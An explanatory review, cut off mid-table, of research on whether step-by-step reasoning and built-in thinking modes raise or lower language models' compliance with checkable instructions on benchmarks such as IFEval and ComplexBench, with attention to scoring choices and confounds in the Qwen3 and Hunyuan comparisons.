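# Whether extended reasoning improves or degrades how faithfully language models follow instructions

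## Reasoning models, checkable instructions and how compliance is scored

Instruction following is the ability of a language model to produce text that meets the explicit requirements in a prompt, such as a word limit or a required format. Since about 2024, many language models have written a long passage of step-by-step reasoning before they answer. This raises their scores in mathematics and programming, but Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, and Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, found that it often makes models worse at meeting simple requirements. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, later found that reasoning improves compliance with some kinds of requirement and reduces it with others. The size of the measured effect depends a good deal on how researchers define following an instruction and which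 outputs they compare.

Suppose a user asks for the average speed, in kilometres per hour, of a train that covers 60 kilometres in 45 minutes, and wants the answer entirely in lowercase with no commas. The reply "The train covers 60 km in 0.75 hours, so its speed is 80 km/h." gives the right speed but contains a comma and a capital T. Another reply, "the average speed is 75 km per hour", meets both formatting requirements but gets the speed wrong.

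Each explicit requirement of this sort is a constraint. Compliance means satisfying the constraints and task accuracy means solving the problem, and an output can achieve either one without the other. Fu and colleagues score the two separately in MathIF, their benchmark of maths problems with constraints attached. A solution counts as correct if its result matches the reference answer, regardless of formatting. Without separate scores, a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

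### Where the reasoning comes from

A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. An ordinary model will usually write one if the prompt asks for it, but developers train reasoning models to write a long one without being asked. A reasoning model's chain of thought is called its reasoning trace, and special tokens mark its start and end. The text after the end token is the final answer, which is usually the only part that a benchmark scores.

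Developers train models to do this in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example outputs, which here are often long reasoning traces from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks each one (for example, by comparing the last number with a known solution), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward doesn't depend on commas or capitals unless the developers add a check for them.

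Qwen3, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba, went through both. For the largest models the Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought about mathematics, code, logic and science, which an earlier reasoning model had written.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with automatic checks. Over 170 training steps this lifted the biggest model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1.
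3. More supervised fine-tuning, on a mixture of examples with and without a reasoning trace.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, instruction following among them.

The smaller Qwen3 models learned mainly by imitating the larger ones.

The mixture in stage 3 gives Qwen3 a thinking mode, a switch that makes the same model either write a reasoning trace (on) or answer directly (off). When the switch is off, the software starts the model's turn with an empty pair of trace markers, and the model goes straight to the final answer.

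### IFEval and ComplexBench

All three studies named at the start use IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a short program can verify, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. A program can check whether a response follows "write 450 to 500 words", for example, but whether it follows "write with a funny tone" is a matter of taste. IFEval has 25 types of constraint. Some apply to the whole text (no commas, all lowercase, a given language, valid JSON), some set counts (of words, paragraphs, bullet points or a particular letter), and others require the model to end with an exact phrase or repeat the request before answering.

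The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints, for a total of 834. Zhou and colleagues attached randomly chosen constraints to simple writing tasks, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited the prompts by hand.

IFEval's programs check only the form of a response. For example, one prompt requires an answer of fewer than 487 words to the question of who built the first artificial ice rink. A short reply passes even if it names the wrong person. IFEval is therefore a fairly pure but narrow measure of compliance.

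ComplexBench covers more tangled requests. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, wrote 1,150 instructions that combine constraints in several ways:

- And: all the constraints apply at once, as in a summary that must use bullet points and stay within 100 words.
- Chain: the model completes several tasks in order, such as giving the year of the Mona Lisa, then its background, then its influence.
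- Selection: a condition decides which constraints apply. If a painting shows an animal, the description must be in English, and otherwise in Chinese.
- Nested: one structure sits inside another, for instance a second condition within one branch of the first.

Wen and colleagues wrote yes/no scoring questions for each instruction, 5,306 in total. If a rule can settle a question, a language model extracts the relevant part of the output and a program checks it. GPT-4 answers the other questions. On a sample of 200 instructions, this procedure agreed with human annotators on 87.8% of the questions. On questions about properties such as length and keywords, agreement was 95.4% with the programs and 82.0% when GPT-4 judged alone.

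The questions also depend on one another. In a Chain, questions about a later task depend on those about the task before it; in a Selection, questions about a branch depend on whether the model chose the right branch. If r(q) is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", the result that counts for question q is

r′(q) = r(q) × the product of r(p) over every question p on which q depends.

The benchmark score is the average r′ across all questions. So a fluent English description of the Mona Lisa, which shows no animal, loses the point for the branch and every point that depends on it, including one for a length limit that the text meets. Scores fall as the instructions' structure becomes more complex: GPT-4 satisfied 88.1% of the questions on And instructions and 67.5% on those that mix Chain with Selection.

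ComplexBench also differs from IFEval by including helpfulness (whether the text completes the basic task) and factual accuracy among its constraints. Its score therefore reflects some task accuracy as well as compliance.

### Hard, soft, strict and loose

Take a prompt with n constraints, and let I(Cᵢ) be 1 if the output satisfies constraint i and 0 if it does not. Fu and colleagues define two scores for the prompt:

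hard accuracy = I(C₁) × I(C₂) × … × I(Cₙ)

soft accuracy = [I(C₁) + I(C₂) + … + I(Cₙ)] / n

Suppose the train question has a third constraint, an answer under 50 words, and the model writes "the train covers 60 km in 0.75 hours, so its speed is 80 km/h". The reply is lowercase and under 50 words but has a comma, so it meets two of the three constraints. Its hard accuracy is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and its soft accuracy is 2/3, or 0.67. Each score for a whole benchmark is the average over its prompts.

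Soft and hard accuracy are equal when there is only one constraint, and the gap between them grows as constraints are added. A model that satisfied each of three constraints with probability 0.8, independently of the others, would average 0.8 on soft accuracy but only 0.51 on hard accuracy.

In IFEval, hard accuracy is called "prompt-level accuracy." Its "instruction-level accuracy" resembles soft accuracy but is the share of all constraints met across all prompts, so prompts with more constraints count for more. If a model misses the only constraint in one prompt and meets two of three in another, soft accuracy is 0.33 (the average of 0 and 0.67), while instruction-level accuracy is 0.5 (two of four).

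IFEval also offers strict and loose versions of both. Strict scoring checks the output as it stands, so an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" fails if the model puts the phrase in bold, because the asterisks used for bold type break the match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the output, covering every combination of three edits: removing the asterisks, removing the first line and removing the last line. If any version passes, the constraint counts as met. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON after a line such as "Sure, here is the answer:", which passes only under loose scoring. But a text that runs over its word limit may also pass once the first line is removed, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

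The results for two 2023 models show how much the choice of scoring method matters. Each column gives four scores for the same set of outputs.

| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.9% | 43.1% |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.3% | 47.0% |
| Instruction-level, strict | 83.6% | 55.8% |
| Instruction-level, loose | 85.4% | 59.1% |

An "IFEval score" can be any of these four accuracies or their average. Li and colleagues use instruction-level loose accuracy, Senthil Kumar reports both strict scores, and *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) reports the average of all four. *Jais 2* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centred models, uses an IFEval-style test in which a reply in the wrong language scores zero however many explicit constraints it meets.

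Papers can report different scores for the same model even when they use the same metric. For Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model in the family, the Qwen Team report prompt-level strict scores of 85.0 with thinking mode on and 83.0 with it off. Senthil Kumar got 73.75 and 75.05, so even the direction of the effect reverses. The Qwen Team sampled with some randomness, while Senthil Kumar always took the most probable next token, but it is unclear whether this accounts for the gaps of 11 points with thinking on and 8 with it off. Scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, also vary between papers. Wen and colleagues report 68.6 on IFEval and 63.8 on ComplexBench, while Li and colleagues, who translated the ComplexBench scoring rules into English themselves, report 75.2 and 55.8. It is safer to compare scores within one paper, where the scoring is the same and, ideally, the settings are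 too.

### Three ways to isolate the effect of reasoning

The simplest experiment is to ask an ordinary model to think step by step. Li and colleagues told the model to "carefully think step by step about the constraints and conditions in the instruction", putting its reasoning after the label "THINK:" and its answer after "ANSWER:". This leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged, but it also adds a reminder of the constraints, which should help compliance, and an extra format to follow, which may hurt it. A change in compliance could therefore come from the reminder or the format as well as from the reasoning. Results from a model with little practice at long reasoning also may not carry over to one trained for it.

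Another approach compares a reasoning model with a related model that answers directly. Li and colleagues, for example, compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share a base. The prompt can stay the same, but the training differs. The direct-answering model may have had more training in following instructions, in which case it would follow them better even if both models skipped the reasoning. Li and colleagues call these comparisons "not fully controlled". The comparisons show what a user gains or loses by picking one model over the other, but they are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

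Switching thinking mode on and off comes closest to a controlled experiment. Senthil Kumar ran five Qwen3 models both ways on all of IFEval, keeping the weights and task prompts identical and changing only the signal in the chat template (the fixed text that the software wraps around a user's message).

The comparison is still partly confounded, because the two modes were trained on different data. In stage 3 of Qwen3's training, the examples with a reasoning trace came from the mathematics, code and science problems of the first stage. The examples without one came from a broader collection that included instruction following, and the Qwen Team assessed their quality with automatically generated checklists. Stage 4 then trained both modes on instructions. A gap between thinking on and thinking off may therefore partly reflect the difference in training data. The Qwen Team also sampled the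 two modes with different settings, which further confounds their own on/off figures. With thinking off, they penalised words that had already appeared, which could affect constraints that call for repetition.

### Removing the trace, and traces that never end

Researchers normally delete the reasoning trace before scoring a reasoning model. Otherwise almost any response would fail an instruction to avoid commas, because of commas in a trace the user may never see. Senthil Kumar removes the trace and passes only the final answer to IFEval's official checker. A separate benchmark, ReasonIF, tests whether the trace itself follows instructions.

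Li and colleagues state that they score the answer, but in one of their illustrative cases they mark a comma-free Italian haiku as breaking the no-comma rule because the reasoning before it contains commas. If they scored other responses the same way, part of the drop they measured in compliance with punctuation rules would be an artefact of the scoring.

A trace can also use up all the tokens a model may generate, which every experiment caps. Fu and colleagues set the limit at 16,384, the Qwen Team at 32,768 for most tests, and Senthil Kumar at 4,096 in a follow-up experiment. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the cap, there is no final answer, and the score depends on the scoring code. A script that deletes everything between the opening and closing markers leaves the unfinished trace in place, because there is no closing marker, and scores it as the answer. A script that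 discards the trace anyway scores an empty string, which contains no commas or capitals but fails any minimum length.

In both cases, the score does not show whether the model would have complied. Truncation also biases the comparison because it mostly affects outputs with reasoning, and it probably affects hard problems most because they tend to produce the longest traces. Readers cannot tell broken constraints from missing answers unless a study reports how many outputs hit the limit.

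Qwen3 partly solves this problem. The software can stop the reasoning trace at a chosen length and insert a sentence saying that time is short, and the model then writes a final answer from its reasoning so far. The Qwen Team did not explicitly train the model to do this; the ability emerged from training on a mixture of examples with and without traces. Stopping the trace leaves room for an answer, but for the longest traces the experiment then measures the effect of interrupted reasoning.

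## Total compliance with reasoning switched on and off

Asking a model to think step by step usually lowers its compliance by several points. Switching on a built-in thinking mode has a much smaller effect. Across nine models that Senthil Kumar ran both ways on IFEval, the change ranged from −3.5 to +3.3 points. Comparisons between related models vary most, from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 6, because the models also differ in their training.

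### Step-by-step prompting

In their preprint, Li and colleagues gave 14 models the IFEval prompts twice, once as written and once with an instruction to think first. Thinking first lowered compliance in every model except Mixtral-8x7B, which improved, and the average change across all 14 was a loss of 5.6 points. Llama-3-8B fell the most, from 75.2 to 59.0. On ComplexBench, every model scored lower with the instruction to think first. The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper covers more than 20 models and also finds consistent drops.

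The table shows results on both benchmarks for ten of the models. In model names, a number followed by B gives the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, step by step | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6 | 76.9 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
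| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

Model size is a poor predictor of how much compliance drops when reasoning is switched on. On IFEval, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.2-1B both lost 8.3 points. The two newest models in the table, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost less than a point each.

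Llama-3-8B lost 16.2 points on IFEval but only 0.9 on ComplexBench. The scoring problem in the haiku example, where Li and colleagues counted commas in the reasoning against the answer, may help explain the gap. IFEval's programs would penalise any reasoning text left in the output, whereas on ComplexBench a language model first extracts the relevant part. But this can't fully explain the results, since Llama-3.2-1B lost more on ComplexBench than on IFEval and GPT-4o-mini lost about the same on both.

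Results for two of the four models missing from the table suggest that the prompt itself causes some of the loss. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning small Qwen models on reasoning traces from R1. These models write a trace by default, so they probably reasoned before their "direct" answers too. Their IFEval scores still fell by 3.1 and 5.8 points with the step-by-step prompt. The two ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes lost hardly more, at 4.3 and 5.9 points. If the distilled models did reason in both conditions, most of their loss must come from something else in the prompt, such as the required "THINK:" and "ANSWER:" labels.

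### Related models trained to reason or to answer directly

Li and colleagues also compare two pairs of related models on IFEval. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2 with thinking and 90.6 without. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a single model with optional thinking, so the second pair is closer to a test of switching reasoning on and off than to a comparison of two models. The table above also gives 90.2 as the model's score with step-by-step reasoning. Both figures may come from the same outputs, because Li and colleagues took the reasoned answers in their worked examples from the thinking version.

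*Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for many competing models, enough to assemble a larger set of pairs. The next table shows results on IFEval, under prompt-level strict scoring, and on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval's kind of constraint to conversations of several turns in eight languages.

| Direct model | Reasoning model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning | Multi-IF, direct | Multi-IF, reasoning |
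|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 65.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 83.9 | 63.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 79.5 | 72.5 | 63.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 81.0 | 72.6 | 55.5 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.0 | 59.0 | 52.1 | 27.0 |

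All three 32B models derive from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On IFEval, the two reasoning models fall on either side of the direct-answering version, with Alibaba's QwQ-32B scoring 4.4 points above it and DeepSeek's distilled model 7.0 points below. Both write long traces, so the 11.4-point gap between them must come mainly from how the two companies trained them. DeepSeek trained its 8B, 14B and 32B distilled models by imitation alone, starting from base models without the training that produced the Instruct versions. Their low scores may therefore reflect a lack of training in following instructions more than any harm from reasoning.

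The first two rows are harder to interpret. R1 trails V3 by 2.8 points on IFEval but leads it by 12.1 on Multi-IF, while o1 leads GPT-4o by 6.1 on IFEval but trails it by 16.8 on Multi-IF. Using either benchmark alone would lead to opposite conclusions about the two companies' reasoning models. OpenAI has also not disclosed how closely o1 and GPT-4o are related.

The same confound appeared in research on a different trait. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) measured a conversational quality it calls "warm restraint". Its early comparisons of separately trained reasoning and chat models suggested that reasoning damages this quality, with differences of −1.9 to −2.7 on its scale. When reasoning was switched on and off within each of 11 models, reasoning caused no significant loss in any model and a significant gain in three. The pooled effect was +0.17, with a 95% confidence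 interval from −0.17 to +0.57. Warm restraint is very different from following rules about commas, but the result shows how a difference between two models can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

### The same weights with thinking on and off

Senthil Kumar avoided this confound by testing each of nine models with thinking mode on and off. Five are from the Qwen3 family and four are from Tencent's Hunyuan family. The pass rates below are prompt-level strict scores on IFEval. "Helped" is the share of prompts that failed with thinking off and passed with it on, and "hurt" is the reverse.

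| Model | Off | On | Change | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 12.6% | 9.1% |
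| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Every Qwen3 model lost a little, three Hunyuan models gained a little and the fourth stayed level. (In the Hunyuan rows, the helped and hurt shares imply a net change one or two prompts more favourable than the pass rates do, which is too little to matter.)

The small totals hide much larger changes underneath. With thinking off, Qwen3-1.7B satisfied every constraint in 338 of the 541 prompts. With thinking on, it passed 45 of the 203 prompts it had previously failed, and failed 64 of the 338 it had previously passed:

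338 + 45 − 64 = 319

The result changed between pass and fail on 109 prompts (20% of the benchmark), for a net loss of 19 prompts (3.5%). If a user could pick the better mode for each prompt, the model would pass 383 prompts (70.8%). The result changed on 10% to 14% of prompts for the other Qwen3 models and on 19% to 24% for the Hunyuan models.

Some of these changes probably have little to do with reasoning. Two drafts of the same letter will differ in length, so one can meet a word limit that the other misses. Comparing two randomly sampled runs in the same mode would show how many prompts change result by chance alone. The changes are not all noise, though, because Senthil Kumar found that compliance rises for some types of constraint and falls for others in both model families.

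The net loss for Qwen3-1.7B is also less certain than it looks. If each of the 109 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 64 to 45 would occur about 8% of the time. At 14B the net loss is only three prompts. The evidence is stronger for the five Qwen3 models together, since every model had a net loss, and thinking hurt 208 times and helped 154 times. But the models are related and were tested on the same prompts, so their results are not independent. Senthil Kumar also repeated the Qwen3 runs with two other random seeds, and every model still had a net loss. This check is limited because a model that always takes the most probable next token makes almost no use of randomness.

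### Alibaba's figures point the other way

*Qwen3 Technical Report* reports higher IFEval scores with thinking mode on than off at all eight model sizes. The last column shows Senthil Kumar's results for the five sizes tested in both studies.

| Model | Off (Alibaba) | On (Alibaba) | Change (Alibaba) | Change (Senthil Kumar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5 | 59.2 | +4.7 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 | 72.5 | +4.3 | −3.5 |
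| Qwen3-4B | 81.2 | 81.9 | +0.7 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 85.0 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8 | 85.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.7 | 86.5 | +2.8 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 | 85.0 | +1.8 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83.2 | 83.4 | +0.2 | – |

Thinking mode also leads at every size on Multi-IF, by 1.4 to 6.5 points.

For the five shared model sizes, Senthil Kumar's scores are lower than Alibaba's by an average of 7.4 points with thinking off and 11.3 with it on. Whatever differs between the two set-ups therefore lowers scores by about four points more with thinking on, which is enough to reverse the direction of thinking's effect.

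Senthil Kumar's use of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, may be part of the reason. In its documentation, the Qwen team warns against greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can degrade performance and cause endless repetition, which may leave no final answer to score. Alibaba's penalty on repeated words could instead favor thinking in the comparison, by lowering the scores with thinking off. Neither study tests these explanations. Senthil Kumar also used greedy decoding for Hunyuan, where it did not put thinking at a disadvantage.

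Alibaba's figures are probably the better guide to what a user will get, because they were measured with the settings recommended for each mode. Senthil Kumar's comparison is cleaner because only the mode changes, but it uses a setting that the developer advises against. In both, the effect on total compliance is under five points. Running both modes several times with the same recommended sampling settings would show whether reasoning raises or lowers Qwen3's total compliance.

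One of Alibaba's internal benchmarks, LengthCtrl, does show a large loss. It measures how close a piece of creative writing comes to a requested length. Qwen3-32B scored 73.5 with thinking on and 87.3 with it off. IFEval's length constraints mostly set a minimum or maximum, so a model can satisfy them while missing a precise target by a wide margin. A small gain on IFEval therefore does not rule out a large loss on a particular kind of instruction.

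### Why prompting costs more than built-in thinking

The models in the prompting experiment were mostly older, and some were very small, so age and size might account for the larger drops. Comparing models of similar size from one developer partly controls for this. The share of constraints met fell by 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B when Li and colleagues prompted it to reason, and by 1.6 points for Qwen3-8B when Senthil Kumar switched thinking on. The gap was narrower between two smaller models, with drops of 4.3 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.0 for Qwen3-1.7B. Both studies used greedy decoding. Li and colleagues used loose scoring and Senthil Kumar used strict scoring, but the more lenient method is unlikely to have made the drops larger.

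Part of the difference arises because a model following the step-by-step prompt lacks the special tokens of a thinking mode, so it has to separate its reasoning from its answer in ordinary text while also following the user's constraints. It may put the label in the wrong place or carry the style of its reasoning into the answer. Small models have more trouble doing all this, but large ones can struggle too, as Llama-3.1-70B's loss of 8.3 points shows.

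Training probably matters more. An ordinary model has seen many examples of direct answers that satisfy a user's constraints, and far fewer in which a long passage of reasoning comes first. The developers of a model with a thinking mode can practise exactly that. *Qwen3 Technical Report* tracks Qwen3-32B through its later training stages:

| Stage just completed | IFEval, thinking on | IFEval, thinking off |
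|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 73.0 | – |
| Fine-tuning on a mixture with and without traces | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task | 85.0 | 83.2 |

After its training on reasoning problems, the model complied with 73.0% of the prompts. The next two stages, the second of which rewarded instruction following directly, raised that by 12 points with reasoning still on. In the finished model, compliance is only 1.8 points higher with reasoning on than off. The two modes were level before the last stage, so this small lead also came from training. Someone who had compared the model before those two stages with an ordinary model that had good instruction training would have found a large deficit and might have blamed it on reasoning.

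The two models that lost least from the step-by-step prompt fit this explanation. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on reasoning data from an R1 model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a thinking mode of its own. The distilled models had plenty of practice at reasoning but still scored poorly on IFEval, so a model seems to also need practice at satisfying constraints after it has reasoned. A more direct test would be to give Qwen3 the step-by-step prompt with thinking off and compare the result with that of its built-in thinking.

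### Newer models and harder tests

In July 2025 Qwen split the two modes of Qwen3 into separate Instruct and Thinking models. Because these models were trained differently, comparing them no longer isolates the effect of reasoning. Later releases made a controlled comparison possible again. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B supports both modes in one model, according to Alibaba Cloud.

Secondary sources suggest that thinking helps this model a great deal on IFBench, a successor to IFEval with 58 new types of constraint that a program can check. Doubleword, a company that sells access to the model, lists a score of 64% with thinking on and credits the measurement to the evaluator Artificial Analysis. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* lists 36.2% for the non-reasoning version without naming a source. If the two scores come from comparable runs, thinking added about 28 points, several times more than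 any gain in the IFEval comparisons above. A gain that large would be plausible if the newer constraints need more counting and planning, since thinking helped with those kinds of requirement in Senthil Kumar's experiment. But the size of the gain is uncertain because one figure is second-hand and the other is unsourced.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) uses IFBench on a larger scale, with 11 pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, to weigh gains in accuracy against the extra tokens reasoning uses. It selected benchmarks partly on whether reasoning made a noticeable difference for at least some models. This is sensible for studying that trade-off, but the chosen benchmarks are likely to overstate how much reasoning matters on a typical test.

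Many newer models also offer several levels of reasoning, which complicates a comparison between on and off. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of structured argument, ran 18 models in 42 reasoning configurations. It tested Qwen3.8-27B at low, medium and extra-high effort, and controlled Gemini 3.8 Flash through a "thinking level" set by Google. For models like these, comparing only two settings could miss a rise in compliance at low effort followed by a fall at high effort.

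Even a true off setting does not always stop a model from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) measured how often models still reasoned when answering questions with reasoning turned off. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 1.3% on yes/no questions, 49.3% on multiple-choice questions and 99.9% on open questions. Strictly instructing the model to give only the answer lowered these rates to 0%, 7.1% and 97.8%. The larger Qwen3 models showed the same order, with the lowest rates on yes/no questions and the highest on open questions.

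When Qwen3's thinking mode is off, any remaining reasoning presumably appears in the visible answer, where it counts towards word limits and can break rules about commas or capitals. This should matter little for IFEval, since writing a poem or a cover letter doesn't require showing any working. On a mathematics problem with added constraints, the model may reason step by step in either mode, in which case the switch mainly changes how much it reasons and whether that reasoning is scored.

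## Which kinds of instruction gain and which lose

Thinking tends to help models meet constraints that require counting or coordination across a whole answer, but it tends to make them worse at meeting constraints on exact wording or punctuation. Senthil Kumar found that switching thinking on in Qwen3 raised compliance by 5.3 points for counting and coordination and lowered it by 8.5 points for exact form. The same pattern appeared in Hunyuan, so it is probably real for at least these two families. The reasons are much less certain, because all three analyses of them have serious weaknesses.

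### Planning and Precision constraints

Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three groups, based on the five Qwen3 models' results with thinking on and off. The "Precision" group contains the types on which thinking consistently lowered compliance. The "Planning" group contains those on which compliance rose or stayed about level and which also seemed to need counting or coordination. The "Neutral" group contains the rest.

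| Group | Change with thinking on (Qwen3) | Types of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | +5.3 | Number of words; frequency of a letter; minimum number of highlighted sections; number of placeholders; number of paragraphs, one of which must start with a given word |
| Precision | −8.5 | All capitals; all lowercase; no commas; answer in double quotation marks; exact last phrase; repeating the request first; two responses with a set separator; a postscript; a given language |
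| Neutral | +0.6 | Number of paragraphs, of sentences or of bullet points; frequency of a keyword; frequency of words in capitals; keywords to include; forbidden words; a title; marked sections; JSON; a choice from fixed options |

The labels fit only roughly, because five of the Neutral types (paragraphs, sentences, bullet points, keywords and words in capitals) also involve counting. Thinking therefore helps with some counting constraints but not all.

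The Qwen3 figures probably exaggerate the split, because the same results were used to sort the instruction types into groups and to compare those groups. A type that lost compliance partly by chance was more likely to end up in Precision, where its chance losses then counted towards the −8.5. Requiring a consistent loss across five models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the models are related and answered the same prompts.

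The split also helps explain why thinking slightly lowered Qwen3's total compliance. Roughly 20% of IFEval's constraints are Planning, 38% are Precision and 42% are Neutral, so the expected change in the share of constraints met is

0.20 × 5.3 − 0.38 × 8.5 + 0.42 × 0.6 ≈ −1.9 points,

which matches the average for the five models. If the Planning and Precision shares were swapped, the same models would show a gain of about 0.6 points. The sign of a small change in total compliance can therefore depend on which constraints the benchmark's designers happened to include.

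### Testing the groups on Hunyuan

A fairer test needs models that played no part in forming the groups. Senthil Kumar kept the groups fixed and applied them to the four Hunyuan models, with these changes in points:

| Group | Hunyuan-1.8B | Hunyuan-4B | Hunyuan-7B | Hunyuan-A13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Precision | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Neutral | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

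Planning improved and Precision worsened in every model, which we would have no reason to expect if the groups had captured only chance differences in Qwen3. This is the best evidence for the split, but the four models are related and were tested on the same prompts, so they count as fewer than four independent tests. The result also applies to each group as a whole, and individual types within a group could still behave differently in the two families.

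The Hunyuan models' average Planning gain of 15.7 points is about three times the Qwen3 gain. The two are not strictly comparable, because the Hunyuan figures weight each type of constraint equally while the Qwen3 figures pool all constraints. Still, a larger gain in Planning and a gain in the Neutral category would explain why thinking raised total compliance in most Hunyuan models but lowered it in Qwen3.

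### Longer answers as an explanation

One simple explanation for the Precision loss is that thinking makes the final answer longer, which gives the model more chances to break an instruction. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of adding a comma at each word. A 170-word answer would then avoid commas 84% of the time, and a 340-word answer 71% of the time.

However, most of Qwen3's answers did not get longer with thinking on. The median length rose by 16 words for the 1.7B model and fell by 2 to 9 words for the others. The mean rose by 11 to 67 words, which suggests that a minority of answers became much longer.

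Senthil Kumar then kept only the pairs of answers that had similar lengths in both modes and recalculated the changes:

| Maximum difference in length | Pairs kept | Planning | Precision | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

The Precision loss shrinks to about 2 points, while most of the Planning gain remains. Senthil Kumar concludes that length accounts for much, but not all, of the loss, and describes the matching as a robustness check rather than a causal estimate.

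That caution matters because breaking a constraint can change an answer's length. A model that fails to repeat the request writes a shorter answer, and a model that gives one response instead of two may write half as much. Matching answers by length removes many of these failures from the data, so the loss would shrink even if length had caused none of the failures.

Unfinished traces may also contribute to the loss. The five models produced 4,170 results with thinking on (834 constraints each), but Senthil Kumar counts only 3,868 with a valid trace and does not explain the other 302. If the scoring code treated unfinished traces as answers, they would fail many Precision constraints, and length matching would then discard them as too long. The modest rise in mean length suggests few such cases, so they are unlikely to explain the whole loss.

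The length of the reasoning trace does not explain much either. Among Qwen3's answers with thinking on, the correlation between trace length and success was −0.10 for Planning and +0.18 for Precision. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Li and colleagues also found only weak correlations on IFEval between the length of the reasoning and its benefit, from −0.18 to +0.15 depending on the model.

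### How closely the trace engages with the constraint

A model might also break a constraint because its reasoning didn't address the constraint. To test this, Senthil Kumar split each trace into overlapping passages and used a cross-encoder, a small model trained to rank search results, to score how relevant each passage was to the constraint. The highest passage score served as the trace's relevance score. To check this measure, Senthil Kumar replaced the constraint with one from another prompt in 50 cases, and the true constraint scored higher in 49.

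The table shows how relevance correlated with compliance. It includes a second measure, cosine similarity, which compares the passage and the constraint after converting each separately into a list of numbers.

| Group | Average relevance (cross-encoder) | r with compliance (cross-encoder) | r with compliance (cosine) |
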